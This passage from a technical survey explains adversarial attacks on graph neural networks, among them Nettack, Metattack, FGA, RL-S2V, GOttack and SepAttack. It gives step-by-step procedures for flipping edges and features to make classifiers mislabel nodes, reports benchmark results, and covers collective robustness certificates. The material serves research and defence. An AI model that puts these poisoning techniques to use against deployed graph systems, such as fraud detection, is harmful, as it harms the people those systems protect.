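Geisler and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified case. They assume that no part of the graph affects more than one attacked node, and that the number of flips needed to make the model misclassify a node depends only on the node's margin and grows with it. Each misclassified node counts as one mistake, so the best plan is to start with the nodes that need the fewest flips and continue until the budget runs out. A loss leads to this plan if it gives no incentive to attack nodes that are already misclassified,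 and a stronger incentive the closer a correctly classified node is to the boundary. The first assumption is the weak point, since a single flip on a real graph can affect many nodes. They defend it for large graphs and small budgets, where the attacked nodes are likely to be far apart.

Cross-entropy restricted to correctly labelled nodes meets both conditions when there are two classes. It worked very well in attacks that make one flip at a time and never undo it, but hardly improved on ordinary cross-entropy in attacks that adjust many possible flips together by gradient steps. Geisler and colleagues attribute this partly to nodes that swing back and forth. Once a node is mislabelled, the flips responsible no longer add to the loss, so the attack reduces their weight to stay within budget and the node returns to its correct label. The tanh margin is still steep just past the boundary,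 so it pushes nodes a safe distance beyond it. Further out it flattens but keeps a slight slope, which is why the useless flip in the table scores 0.04 rather than zero.

In the Cora-ML experiments, the choice of loss clearly affected a GCN's accuracy after an attack. These are the accuracies after attacks by projected gradient descent, one of the methods that adjust many flips together. The accuracy before any attack was 82.7%.

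| Edges flipped | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 72.6% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| 25% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 53.7% |

At a budget of 1%, the tanh margin lowered the model's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.2. At 25%, the drops were 29.0 and 20.9 points, so the tanh margin's relative advantage was smaller. This fits the explanation, because wasted flips matter less to an attacker who has many. To see where the wasted flips went, Geisler and colleagues also attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, and flipped 1% of the edges. With cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes that the model had already mislabelled before the attack. In some runs on other graphs, the loss kept rising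 while accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

The tanh margin isn't always the strongest choice. Geisler and colleagues tested the changed graphs on a GNN with their own defence, which replaces the usual averaging of neighbours with something closer to a median. Cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin at 5% (77.5% accuracy against 77.9%) and clearly more at 25% (68.4% against 71.6%). But they had built the changed graphs against an ordinary GCN, so nodes near that model's boundary may not have been near the defended model's boundary.

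### Guarantees for single nodes and for whole graphs

The same inequality matters to a defender who wants a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no graph in Φ can change a given prediction. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

The obvious way to certify a whole graph is to certify each node separately and count the successes. If G is the clean graph, this count gives at best the left-hand side of

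(1/n) Σ_v min over G′ in Φ of 1[f_v(G′) = f_v(G)] ≤ min over G′ in Φ of (1/n) Σ_v 1[f_v(G′) = f_v(G)]

while a defender who faces a global attack cares about the right-hand side. This is the earlier inequality turned upside down, except that certificates are about changed predictions and not wrong ones. In the three-node example with one flip, separate certificates cover none of the nodes, because some flip can break each of them. Yet two of the three predictions are certain to survive any joint attack. Separate certificates are valid against a joint attack, but they are too pessimistic.

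Schuchardt and colleagues correct for this with what they call the first collective certificate. Their method takes existing certificates for single nodes and asks how many of them an attacker could defeat at the same time. For an attacker who may only add words to papers, it works as follows:

1. For each paper v, the existing certificate supplies p_v, the smallest number of added words at which it can no longer guarantee v's label.
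2. The defender works out v's receptive field, the set of nodes whose features can affect v. For a two-layer GCN these are the nodes within two hops, and words added elsewhere don't count against v.
3. A computer program looks for the attacker's best way to spread a total budget of r words over the graph. It chooses a number b_u of added words for each paper u, and counts v as lost only if the b_u in v's receptive field add up to at least p_v.
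4. The papers that remain after the worst possible spread are certified together.

Suppose three papers have receptive fields that don't overlap, and their values of p_v are 2, 3 and 4. With a budget of 5 words, separate certificates guarantee none of the three labels, since 5 words are enough to defeat any one of them. A joint attacker can defeat the first two papers with 2 + 3 words, but then has none left for the third. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three labels stays the same.

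Finding the worst spread of the attacker's budget exactly takes too long on a large graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions, which gives a linear program that computers can solve quickly. The attacker can then add half a word or defeat two-thirds of a certificate. In the example with a budget of 4, a real attacker can defeat only one certificate, but with fractions allowed, the attacker defeats the first fully and two-thirds of the second, leaving 1.33 labels guaranteed instead of 2. Because this relaxation gives the attacker extra options, the guarantee can be too low but never too high.

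On Citeseer, they certified a GCN against an attacker who deletes words, using certificates based on randomised smoothing, in which the model labels many randomly altered copies of the graph and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. They measured the average certifiable radius, which averages over all budgets and weights each by the share of nodes certified at that budget. It rose from 7.18 deleted words with separate certificates to 351.73 with the collective one, and each calculation took 0.29 seconds on average. Even 351.73 deletions is a modest budget, about one word for every six papers. The separate certificates give a much smaller radius because they are calculated as if the attacker could use every deletion near each paper at once.

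Judged by the share of nodes covered, Cora-ML looked safest under separate certificates, but PubMed looked safest under the collective certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this change to the structure of the graphs, which only the collective certificate takes into account.

The collective certificate does no better than counting separately certified nodes if the attacker can add edges, because he can then bring any node within two hops of any other, and every receptive field grows to cover the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that edge additions are inherently harder to handle and less relevant in practice. The claim that they are less relevant is hard to reconcile with Metattack, since about 80% of the changes it made to Cora-ML were insertions. The collective certificate does help against edge deletions. On Cora-ML, with a total budget of 1,000, limiting the attacker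 to one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes.

The certificate is also still somewhat pessimistic where it applies, because the program counts how many changes fall within each receptive field but not which changes they are. It therefore accounts for the shared budget but not for conflicts like the one around paper u, where the same link hurts one neighbour and helps another.

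A later paper, *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024), covers edges added by attackers who inject new nodes and connect them to existing ones. As before, the attacker must use one shared graph to disrupt as many predictions as possible, and the certificate limits how many he can disrupt. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so the certificate again uses a linear programming relaxation. In the experiments, it guaranteed a significantly larger share of predictions than existing approaches and worked against larger attacks.

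## How does an attack on one chosen node work?

A targeted attacker has to find the right changes among a huge number of possible ones. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to do this with a simplified model and a step-by-step search.

The attacker chooses a target node v and a set of attacker nodes, which are the nodes he can edit. He can flip any feature of an attacker node and add or remove any edge connected to one. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, as when a fraudster edits his own account. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, so the attacker has to edit other nodes, such as hijacked accounts near the target.

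Ideally, the attacker would retrain the GCN on every graph within the budget and choose the one that gives the target the lowest margin. This is infeasible even on a small graph like Cora-ML, where a direct attack with five edge flips has more than a thousand trillion possible results. Nettack instead trains a surrogate once, on the clean graph, and then makes one change at a time while keeping the surrogate's weights fixed.

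### The surrogate loss

The surrogate is the linearised GCN, softmax(Â² X W). If y is the target's current class, the surrogate loss, computed before softmax, is

L = max over c ≠ y of [Â² X W]_vc − [Â² X W]_vy

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the surrogate mislabels the target.

The product X W contains each paper's own class scores, and row v of Â² contains the weights used to combine them into the final scores of the target, v. Flipping an edge changes these weights, while changing a feature alters one paper's own scores.

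### One greedy step

A graph of four papers illustrates the search. The target v and papers a and b are about neural networks and are all linked to each other. Paper b is also linked to t, a theory paper. Because there are only two classes, we can represent each paper's scores by one number, its theory score minus its neural-networks score. This is −1 for v, a and b, and 4 for t.

On the clean graph, L is −0.306 − 0.306 − 0.265 + 4 × 0.102, or −0.47, so the surrogate labels v correctly. In a direct attack, the attacker can flip three edges and can also change v's words. For example, adding a word that counts 1 more towards theory than towards neural networks moves v's own number from −1 to 0. The table shows how much each paper counts towards v after each change.

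| Change | v | a | b | t | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.265 | 0.102 | −0.47 |
| Remove v–a | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.265 | 0.125 | −0.27 |
| Remove v–b | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.136 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Add v–t | 0.292 | 0.241 | 0.292 | 0.241 | +0.14 |
| Add the word to v | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.265 | 0.102 | −0.16 |

Linking v to t raises the loss the most and makes it positive, so Nettack adds this link. Removing the link between v and b works against the attack, even though b is a paper of v's own class, because b was v's only route to t.

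If the attacker controlled only a, the best edge flip would be to link a to t. This would raise L only to −0.09, so the influencer attack needs at least two changes, compared with one for the direct attack.

After each change, Nettack rescores all the remaining candidates on the new graph. It continues until the budget runs out, even if the surrogate already mislabels the target. This is sensible because the victim is a different model and may still label the target correctly when L is only just above zero. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best single change each time, so it can miss two changes that only work well together.

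### Scoring thousands of changes quickly

A direct attack on Cora-ML has 2,809 possible edge flips and 2,879 possible word changes each round. Recomputing all of Â² for each flip would take far too long, but the attack needs only row v, and most of that row's entries are zero.

The nonzero entries also take little computation to update. The entry for v and u is the sum of 1/d_k over every paper k linked to both, divided by √(d_v d_u), where each paper counts as linked to itself. Flipping the edge between papers m and n changes only the degrees of m and n and their terms in the sum. Zügner and colleagues prove that updating each entry therefore takes constant time, however large the graph is.

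In the example, v and a have v, a and b in common, so the sum on the clean graph is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. Adding v–t raises v's degree from 3 to 4 (including the self-edge), which changes one term from 1/3 to 1/4. The new sum is 5/6, and dividing it by √(4 × 3) gives the 0.241 in the table.

Word changes are easier still. Flipping word i in paper u changes the gap between a wrong class c and the true class y by

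[Â²]_vu (W_ic − W_iy)

with a plus sign if the attacker adds the word and a minus sign if he removes it. The surrogate is linear in the features, so this is the exact change and not an estimate.

The total running time grows in proportion to Δ · |A| · (N · h + D), where |A| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, D the number of features and h the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood.

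### Keeping the changes unnoticed

Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone doesn't make an attack hard to spot, so Nettack skips any change that fails either of two tests.

One test protects the degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^−α. The attacker estimates the exponent from the n nodes with at least d_min edges:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(d_i / (d_min − ½))

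Nettack fits a power-law exponent to the node degrees of the clean graph, of the changed graph and of both combined. If two separate exponents fit the degrees much better than one shared exponent, the graphs look different. The statistic Λ is twice the difference in log-likelihood between these two fits, and Nettack accepts an edge flip only if Λ stays below 0.004.

This limit is very strict. At the usual 5% significance level, Λ could rise to about 3.84. With a limit of 0.004, even two samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time. However, the test measures only the degree distribution of the whole graph. Increasing a target's edges from three to eight barely changes the distribution over 2,810 nodes, though somebody who looked at that paper might well notice.

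The other test applies to added words. Removing a word always passes, because it creates no new combination of words. For an addition, the attacker builds a network in which two words are linked if they have appeared in the same paper. The attacker then calculates the probability of reaching the new word by picking one of the paper's original words at random and stepping to a random linked word. This probability must be more than half the highest that any word could have.

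Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has 10 linked words, and "approach", which has 100. A word linked to both would be reached with probability ½ (1/10 + 1/100) = 0.055, so the threshold is half that, 0.0275. If "inference" is linked only to "bayesian", its probability is 0.05 and it passes. A word linked only to "approach" gets 0.005 and fails, because appearing alongside such a common word is weak evidence that it fits the paper.

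The test changed which words Nettack used. Its most frequent choices for neural-networks papers included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which already occurred 25 and 28 times in that class. Without the tests, they included "david", which had never occurred there. The constrained attack still succeeded against the surrogate, and it needed about three changes on average when it could change both edges and words. Changing only edges did more damage than changing only words.

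### The results of 2018

For the main experiments, Zügner and colleagues chose targets that the surrogate had labelled correctly. Each attack could make at most d + 2 changes, where d is the target's degree. Influencer attacks used five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes. After each attack, they trained the victim model from scratch on the changed graph.

On Cora-ML, a GCN labelled 90% of the targets correctly when trained on the clean graph. That share fell to 1% after direct attacks and to 67% after influencer attacks. The table gives the share for each victim model.

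| Graph and victim | Clean | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
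| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Column Network, another GNN, held up best, especially on PolBlogs. Unlike a GNN, DeepWalk ignores node features and learns a position for each node from random walks through the graph. Its steep fall suggests that the changed edges are misleading in themselves and don't just exploit a quirk of the GCN.

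The "random" attack links the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. It did more damage than the influencer attack in all nine rows, so access to the target's own edges mattered more than a careful choice of changes elsewhere. Oddly, in the last row, DeepWalk did much better after the influencer attack than on the clean graph.

Well-connected targets were only slightly harder to attack:

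| Target's degree | Correct on clean graph | Correct after direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| over 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

However, the budget grew with the target's degree. An attack on a node with 150 edges was allowed 152 changes, so these figures don't show that a few false links can fool the model about such a node.

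Nettack assumes that the attacker has the entire graph. To test it with less information, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of Cora-ML, starting with the target's neighbours and adding nodes further and further away. They trained the surrogate on this part, computed the changes there and copied them into the full graph. Direct attacks did significant damage with only 10% of the graph, although they needed fewer changes with the full graph. Influencer attacks needed 75% of the graph to succeed, and also needed more changes.

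### Following the gradient

The "gradient" column in the results refers to the fast gradient sign method, an attack on image classifiers that Zügner and colleagues adapted to graphs. Gradients are useful to an attacker because a single calculation gives a value for every possible edge. A few months after Nettack, *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the fast gradient attack (FGA), which relies entirely on gradients. The paper presents FGA partly as a privacy tool that social network users could use to avoid being identified.

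FGA works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the target alone, and its gradient with respect to every entry of A.
3. Average the entries for (i, j) and (j, i), since the graph is undirected.
4. Pick the pair with the largest absolute gradient. If the gradient is positive, add the edge, and if it is negative, remove it. Skip pairs where this is impossible, such as a positive gradient for an edge that already exists.
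5. Repeat from step 2 on the changed graph until the budget is used up.

The attacker can limit the search to the target's own edges, limit it to edges elsewhere, or allow any edge in the graph.

Gradients can be inaccurate here because they describe the effect of a very small change, while an edge is either present or absent. In the four-paper example, adding v–t should raise the loss by 1.35 according to the slope of L, but it actually raises it by 0.61. Removing v–a should raise the loss by 0.15 and actually raises it by 0.20. Choosing by gradient still gives the right flip in this example, but on Cora-ML Zügner and colleagues found edges for which the gradient had the wrong sign.

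Chen and colleagues reported that FGA fooled the model about more targets than Nettack and changed fewer links. Later comparisons favored Nettack. In *GOttack* (2025), Alom, Ngo and colleagues allowed each attack to change one edge and tested both on five graphs and three GNNs. Nettack had the higher misclassification rate in 13 of the 15 cases. Nettack also did better than FGA when Ngo and colleagues retested them in 2026. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on attacks that distort a GNN's confidence, still describes FGA as widely used.

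Computing a gradient for every pair of nodes takes a lot of computation on a large graph. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) introduced SGA, which extracts a much smaller subgraph centred on the target and searches only there. In the timings by Alom and colleagues, SGA took 68 seconds on PubMed, against 244 for Nettack and 534 for FGA. SGA was slower than FGA on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers with about 66 edges per node, taking 336 seconds against 223, probably because neighbourhoods in such a dense graph are large.

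SGA also deals with vanishing gradients. When a model is very confident in the right class, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker little information. With two classes and a logit margin of 10, for example, the model's probability for the true class is 0.99995, and the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of about 0.00005. SGA corrects for this with a scale factor. Dividing the logits by 5 would reduce the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88, and raise the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the new margin to 0.12.

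### Learning from the victim's answers

All of these attacks need either the victim's weights or a surrogate, and Jin and colleagues point out that training a surrogate requires labels that an attacker may not have. RL-S2V, introduced in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* by Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), needs only the victim's predicted labels. It treats the attack as a game that a program learns to play from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. This group, which is not the one behind the universal attack, calls RL-S2V "non-targeted" in the sense used for image classifiers.

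Each move adds or removes one edge. After a fixed number of moves, the program gets a reward of 1 if the victim mislabels the target and −1 if it doesn't. Over many such rounds, the program learns a Q-function, which estimates the final reward for each possible move. The Q-function is itself a GNN (structure2vec, hence "S2V"), so it can be applied to targets and graphs outside the training data.

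RL-S2V chooses one end of an edge and then the other, which takes about 5,400 evaluations per move on the version of Cora used to test it. Scoring every possible edge would take about 3.7 million.

The node classification test was much narrower than the method allows, because the attacker could delete only one edge, within two hops of the target. RL-S2V lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%, close to the 70.7% reached by trying every permitted deletion. Random changes lowered it to 78.5%. GradArgmax, a gradient attack that appeared three months before FGA and uses almost the same rule, lowered it to 71.3%.

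Dai and colleagues then applied the learned Q-function to new targets without querying the victim again. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best possible attack would have lowered it to 70.8%. The program had therefore learned something general about which edges matter, but it caused only about half the possible drop in accuracy. Because it deleted only one edge per target, the experiment provides little evidence of how well reinforcement learning would plan a longer series of changes.

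*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) applies the same approach to fake nodes. Its attack, TIRBA, is for an attacker who isn't allowed to edit existing accounts or links but can create new ones. It learns from the victim model's prediction scores, which carry more information than labels, and also uses information about the target and the typical features of each class. TIRBA uses an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program chooses moves and another estimates how good the result is. Dai and colleagues tried this kind of method in 2018 and found Q-learning more stable.

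### One attacker node

Finkelshtein and colleagues restrict the attacker more tightly than Nettack's influencer attacks do. Their attacker controls a single node, usually picked at random from those that can affect the target. In their example, a malicious user writes a post that gets another user blocked. The basic version of this evasion attack changes only features.

The attacker computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to each of the attacker node's features. If the features are words that are present or absent, he flips the one with the largest gradient, recomputes and repeats. He stops when the prediction changes or when he reaches the limit on flipped words, which is lower than the average number of words per node. If the features are continuous, as on PubMed, he repeatedly moves them a little in the direction of the gradient, then cuts the changes back to stay within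 the limits on their size and number.

The choice of attacker node makes a large difference. These are a GCN's accuracies on Cora:

| Attacker node | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Random, at least two hops from the target | 76.5% |
| Random, within reach of the target | 71.5% |
| Two random nodes | 67.8% |
| The node with the largest gradient | 64.4% |
| The target's neighbour with the fewest edges | 61.2% |
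| The target itself | 53.4% |

Choosing the neighbour with the fewest edges requires no access to the model, yet it beat choosing by gradient on all three citation graphs and did about equally well on the Twitter graph. It works because each edge has weight 1/√(d_u d_v), so a node with few edges passes more along each of them.

In another version of the attack, a random attacker node adds or removes one of its edges. To save time, the attacker considers new edges only to nodes close enough for the change to reach the target, which for a two-layer GCN means the target and its neighbours. Changing one edge this way lowered accuracy on Cora to 70.5%, slightly lower than when the random attacker changed words.

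### Choosing candidates by their position

GOttack uses Nettack's surrogate loss but scores far fewer edges. Alom and colleagues start from graphlets, small connected patterns such as a path or a star. The 30 graphlets with two to five nodes contain 73 different positions in total, called orbits. In a five-node path, the two ends share one orbit because swapping them leaves the pattern unchanged.

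The attacker counts how often each node in the graph occupies each orbit and notes the node's two most frequent orbits. GOttack adds or removes edges only between the target and nodes whose top two orbits are 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node path. Orbit 18 is the end of the tail in a fork-shaped pattern, three steps from the tips of the fork. About 23% of nodes qualify. Counting the orbits on Cora takes 0.17 seconds, and the same counts work for every target.

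Alom and colleagues reason that such nodes lie at the edge of the network, far from most targets, and so tend to belong to other classes. They support the choice by showing how often Nettack, which has no information about orbits, picks the same nodes:

| Graph | Share of all nodes | Nettack's first change | Nettack's second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
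| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The preference is strong on the first three graphs, but the first change shows almost none on PubMed and BlogCatalog. The explanation is also uncertain. GOttack added more nodes of other classes than of the target's own class to the part of the graph that affects the target, but the difference was smaller than for other attacks. Nodes at the ends of paths may simply have few edges, in which case GOttack would benefit from the same large edge weights as the rule of Finkelshtein and colleagues.

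With a budget of one edge, GOttack had the highest misclassification rate in 7 of 15 settings. Alom and colleagues report overall rates of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which are the medians of the 15 results. The means are 46.3% for SGA, 45.9% for GOttack and 44.8% for Nettack, so GOttack leads by median but not by mean. Over budgets of one to five edges, GOttack's mean was 58% and the next best attacks reached 57%.

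GOttack's speed advantage is also uneven. On BlogCatalog, it took 512 seconds, about 56% of Nettack's time, but FGA took only 223 seconds. On PubMed, GOttack and Nettack took almost equally long. GOttack's main contribution is therefore the finding that an attacker can ignore three-quarters of the nodes and lose very little effectiveness.

### A formula instead of a search

Mafi and colleagues do without a step-by-step search in their 2026 attack, SepAttack, which changes only features. In the linearised GCN, a change ΔX to the features moves the class scores by exactly Â² ΔX W. They work out which ΔX of a given total size moves the scores furthest, and find that the best change to feature i of node u is proportional to

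√d_u · w_i

where d_u is the node's degree including its self-edge. The numbers w_i come from the weight matrix W alone and describe the combination of features to which the class scores react most strongly (in mathematical terms, its top singular vector). The graph therefore decides how much to change each node, the model decides which features to change, and neither calculation depends on the other.

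If the attacker can edit only some nodes, he applies the same rule to those. If each feature records whether a word is present, he flips the permitted entries with the largest products. Mafi and colleagues don't claim that these adapted versions are optimal.

Nettack's score for a word change, [Â²]_vu (W_ic − W_iy), is also a graph factor times a weight factor, but its graph factor depends on the target and its weight factor depends on the two classes involved. SepAttack drops both dependencies. This makes it fast but less specific, because its formula maximises how far the scores move, regardless of whether they move towards a wrong class. In a direct attack there is only one node to edit, so the degree factor has no effect and the ranking of words depends only on w.

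Despite this, Mafi and colleagues report that SepAttack outperformed Nettack and another gradient-based method, IG-Attack, in all 20 of their targeted comparisons on Cora and Citeseer, and ran up to about 70 times as fast as Nettack. However, SepAttack cannot change edges, and edge changes did more damage than word changes in the original Nettack experiments, so an attacker who can add links to the target would still have good reason to do so.

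## How does an attack on overall accuracy work?

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it searches, which is reasonable for a handful of changes around one paper. A global attack may change hundreds of edges, and a model trained on the changed graph can learn quite different weights. Metattack, the 2019 attack by Zügner and Günnemann, exploits this by looking for edge changes that cause training to produce a less accurate model.

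### A problem inside a problem

Metattack is a poisoning attack, so the victim trains after the attacker has finished. If θ stands for the model's weights, the attacker wants

max over G′ in Φ of L_test(f_θ*(G′)), where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(f_θ(G′))

L_train is the loss on the labelled papers, and L_test is the loss on the unlabelled ones. This is a bilevel problem, in which the inner problem is ordinary training and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of graph. Every candidate graph has its own θ*, and Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, so finding the best first flip exactly would take about that many training runs.

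The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model it is attacking. The surrogate is the same linearised GCN as in Nettack, except that the attacker keeps the softmax when computing the loss.

### Replacing the missing labels

To compute L_test, the attacker would need the true labels of the unlabelled papers. Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes.

Meta-Train maximises L_train instead, because a model that can't fit the papers it trained on will probably do badly on the others. But an overfitted model has a low training loss and still makes many mistakes on new papers, so Meta-Train misses attacks that work by causing overfitting.

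Meta-Self measures the damage using guessed labels for the unlabelled papers. The attacker gets these labels from a surrogate trained on the clean graph and treats them as correct. The surrogate still trains only on the real labels.

Some of the guesses are wrong, but this seems to weaken the attack only slightly. Zügner and Günnemann also ran the attack with all the true labels, which no real attacker would have. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, a GCN mislabelled 21.0% of the unlabelled papers, compared with 24.5% when the attack used guesses. Across all their graphs and victim models, the version with true labels ranked only slightly higher. One possible reason is that both versions maximise cross-entropy, which can waste flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. When the surrogate's guesses are treated as the true labels, no nodes count as misclassified at the start.

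### The gradient through training

Metattack avoids millions of training runs by computing the meta-gradient, which is how much a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix A would change the loss after training.

A simple example shows how it differs from an ordinary gradient. A model has one weight w and gives each paper the score w·x, where x is an average over the paper's neighbourhood. The only labelled paper should score 1, so the training loss is ½(wx − 1)². Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.5. The slope of the loss at w = 0 is −x, so the step gives w = 0.5x.

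Suppose x is 1 for both the labelled paper and a test paper far away in the graph. Training gives w = 0.5, and the test paper gets a score of 0.5. The attacker then adds a link that lowers the labelled paper's x to 0.2. Training now gives w = 0.1, and the test paper's score falls to 0.1, although the new link is far outside its neighbourhood. An attacker who kept w fixed at 0.5 would calculate that the link has no effect on the test paper's score.

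The real surrogate takes 100 training steps, each of the form

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

where α is the learning rate (the actual version adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next). Every step is a differentiable formula that contains A. The chain rule can therefore follow the influence of A from the final weights back to the initial ones:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

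The first term is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay the same. The second is its effect through the weights, which was the only effect in the tiny model. The name comes from meta-learning, where researchers use the same calculation to tune the settings of a learning procedure. Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph as one of these settings and tune it to make learning fail.

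### One flip per round

The full attack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and guess the missing labels.
2. Start again from random weights, train for 100 steps on the current graph, and store the weights after each step.
3. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Turn each gradient into a score.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score that satisfies the constraints, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

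Step 4 follows the same rule as FGA, which adds an edge if its gradient is positive and removes one if it is negative. If g is the meta-gradient for a pair and a is its entry in the adjacency matrix, the score is g · (1 − 2a). This leaves g unchanged for a missing edge and reverses its sign for an existing one, as in these invented examples:

| Pair | Gradient | Score | Effect of the only possible flip |
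|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked | +0.8 | +0.8 | adding the edge raises the loss |
| Not linked | −0.9 | −0.9 | adding the edge lowers the loss |
| Linked | −1.1 | +1.1 | removing the edge raises the loss |
| Linked | +1.5 | −1.5 | removing the edge lowers the loss |

Metattack would remove the edge in the third row. The gradient in the fourth row is larger, but following it would mean strengthening an edge that already has full strength.

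The constraints in step 5 are Nettack's test on the degree distribution and a rule that no node may lose its last edge. When Zügner and Günnemann dropped the degree test on Citeseer, the attack did little extra damage.

Each round requires a new training run, so 399 flips on Cora-ML take 39,900 training steps. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker must store a gradient for every pair of nodes as well as the weights. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit for an ordinary graphics card at about 20,000 nodes.

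### Cheaper approximations

The simplest shortcut is to drop the second term of the meta-gradient and treat the trained weights as if they didn't depend on the graph. This removes most of the attack's effect. On Cora-ML, the simplified attack raised a GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 17.2%.

In a better shortcut, the attacker computes the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to A after each training step, with the current weights held fixed, and adds up these gradients. A pair scores highly if changing it would have raised the loss throughout training. The attacker no longer has to store the weights or compute second derivatives. The method can use the training loss (A-Meta-Train), the loss on guessed labels (A-Meta-Self) or an equal mix of the two (A-Meta-Both).

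This kind of approximation allowed Zügner and Günnemann to attack PubMed. Changing 5% of its edges raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. DICE is a baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to randomly remove links within classes and add links between classes.

### The results of 2019

For the main experiments, Zügner and Günnemann prepared attacks for five random choices of the labelled nodes and trained each victim model ten times per attack. These are the misclassification rates, in per cent, with 5% of the edges changed:

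| Graph and victim | Clean | DICE | A-Meta-Both | Meta-Train | Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 17.3 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 28.3 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.6 |
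| PolBlogs, GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 7.6 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 59.0 |

Meta-Self did the most damage to the GCN on all three graphs. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN and Column Network both did worse than logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the papers' words.

The attack worked less reliably on models unlike the surrogate. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk mislabelled 59% of the blogs after the attack, which is worse than random guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer, however, Meta-Self had no effect on DeepWalk's misclassification rate, while DICE's random changes raised it by more than four percentage points.

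Changing 1% of Cora-ML's edges raised the GCN's misclassification rate only to 17.0%, an increase within the margin of error. Changing 10% raised it to 34.5% with Meta-Self and 37.3% with Meta-Train. Meta-Self caused about 10 extra mistakes with 80 edge flips, 200 with 399 and 450 with 798. The average number of extra mistakes per flip grew with the budget, at least up to 10% of edges, whereas it shrank in the evasion attacks of Geisler and colleagues on the same graph.

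Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who has access to only 30% of the nodes. The attacker computes the flips on this part of the graph and then applies them to the full graph. With a budget of 10%, this raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML to 21.2%, far below the 34.5% reached when the attacker has the full graph. Zügner and Günnemann describe the effect as consistent across graphs, but the GCN's rate on Citeseer rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%, again within the margin of error.

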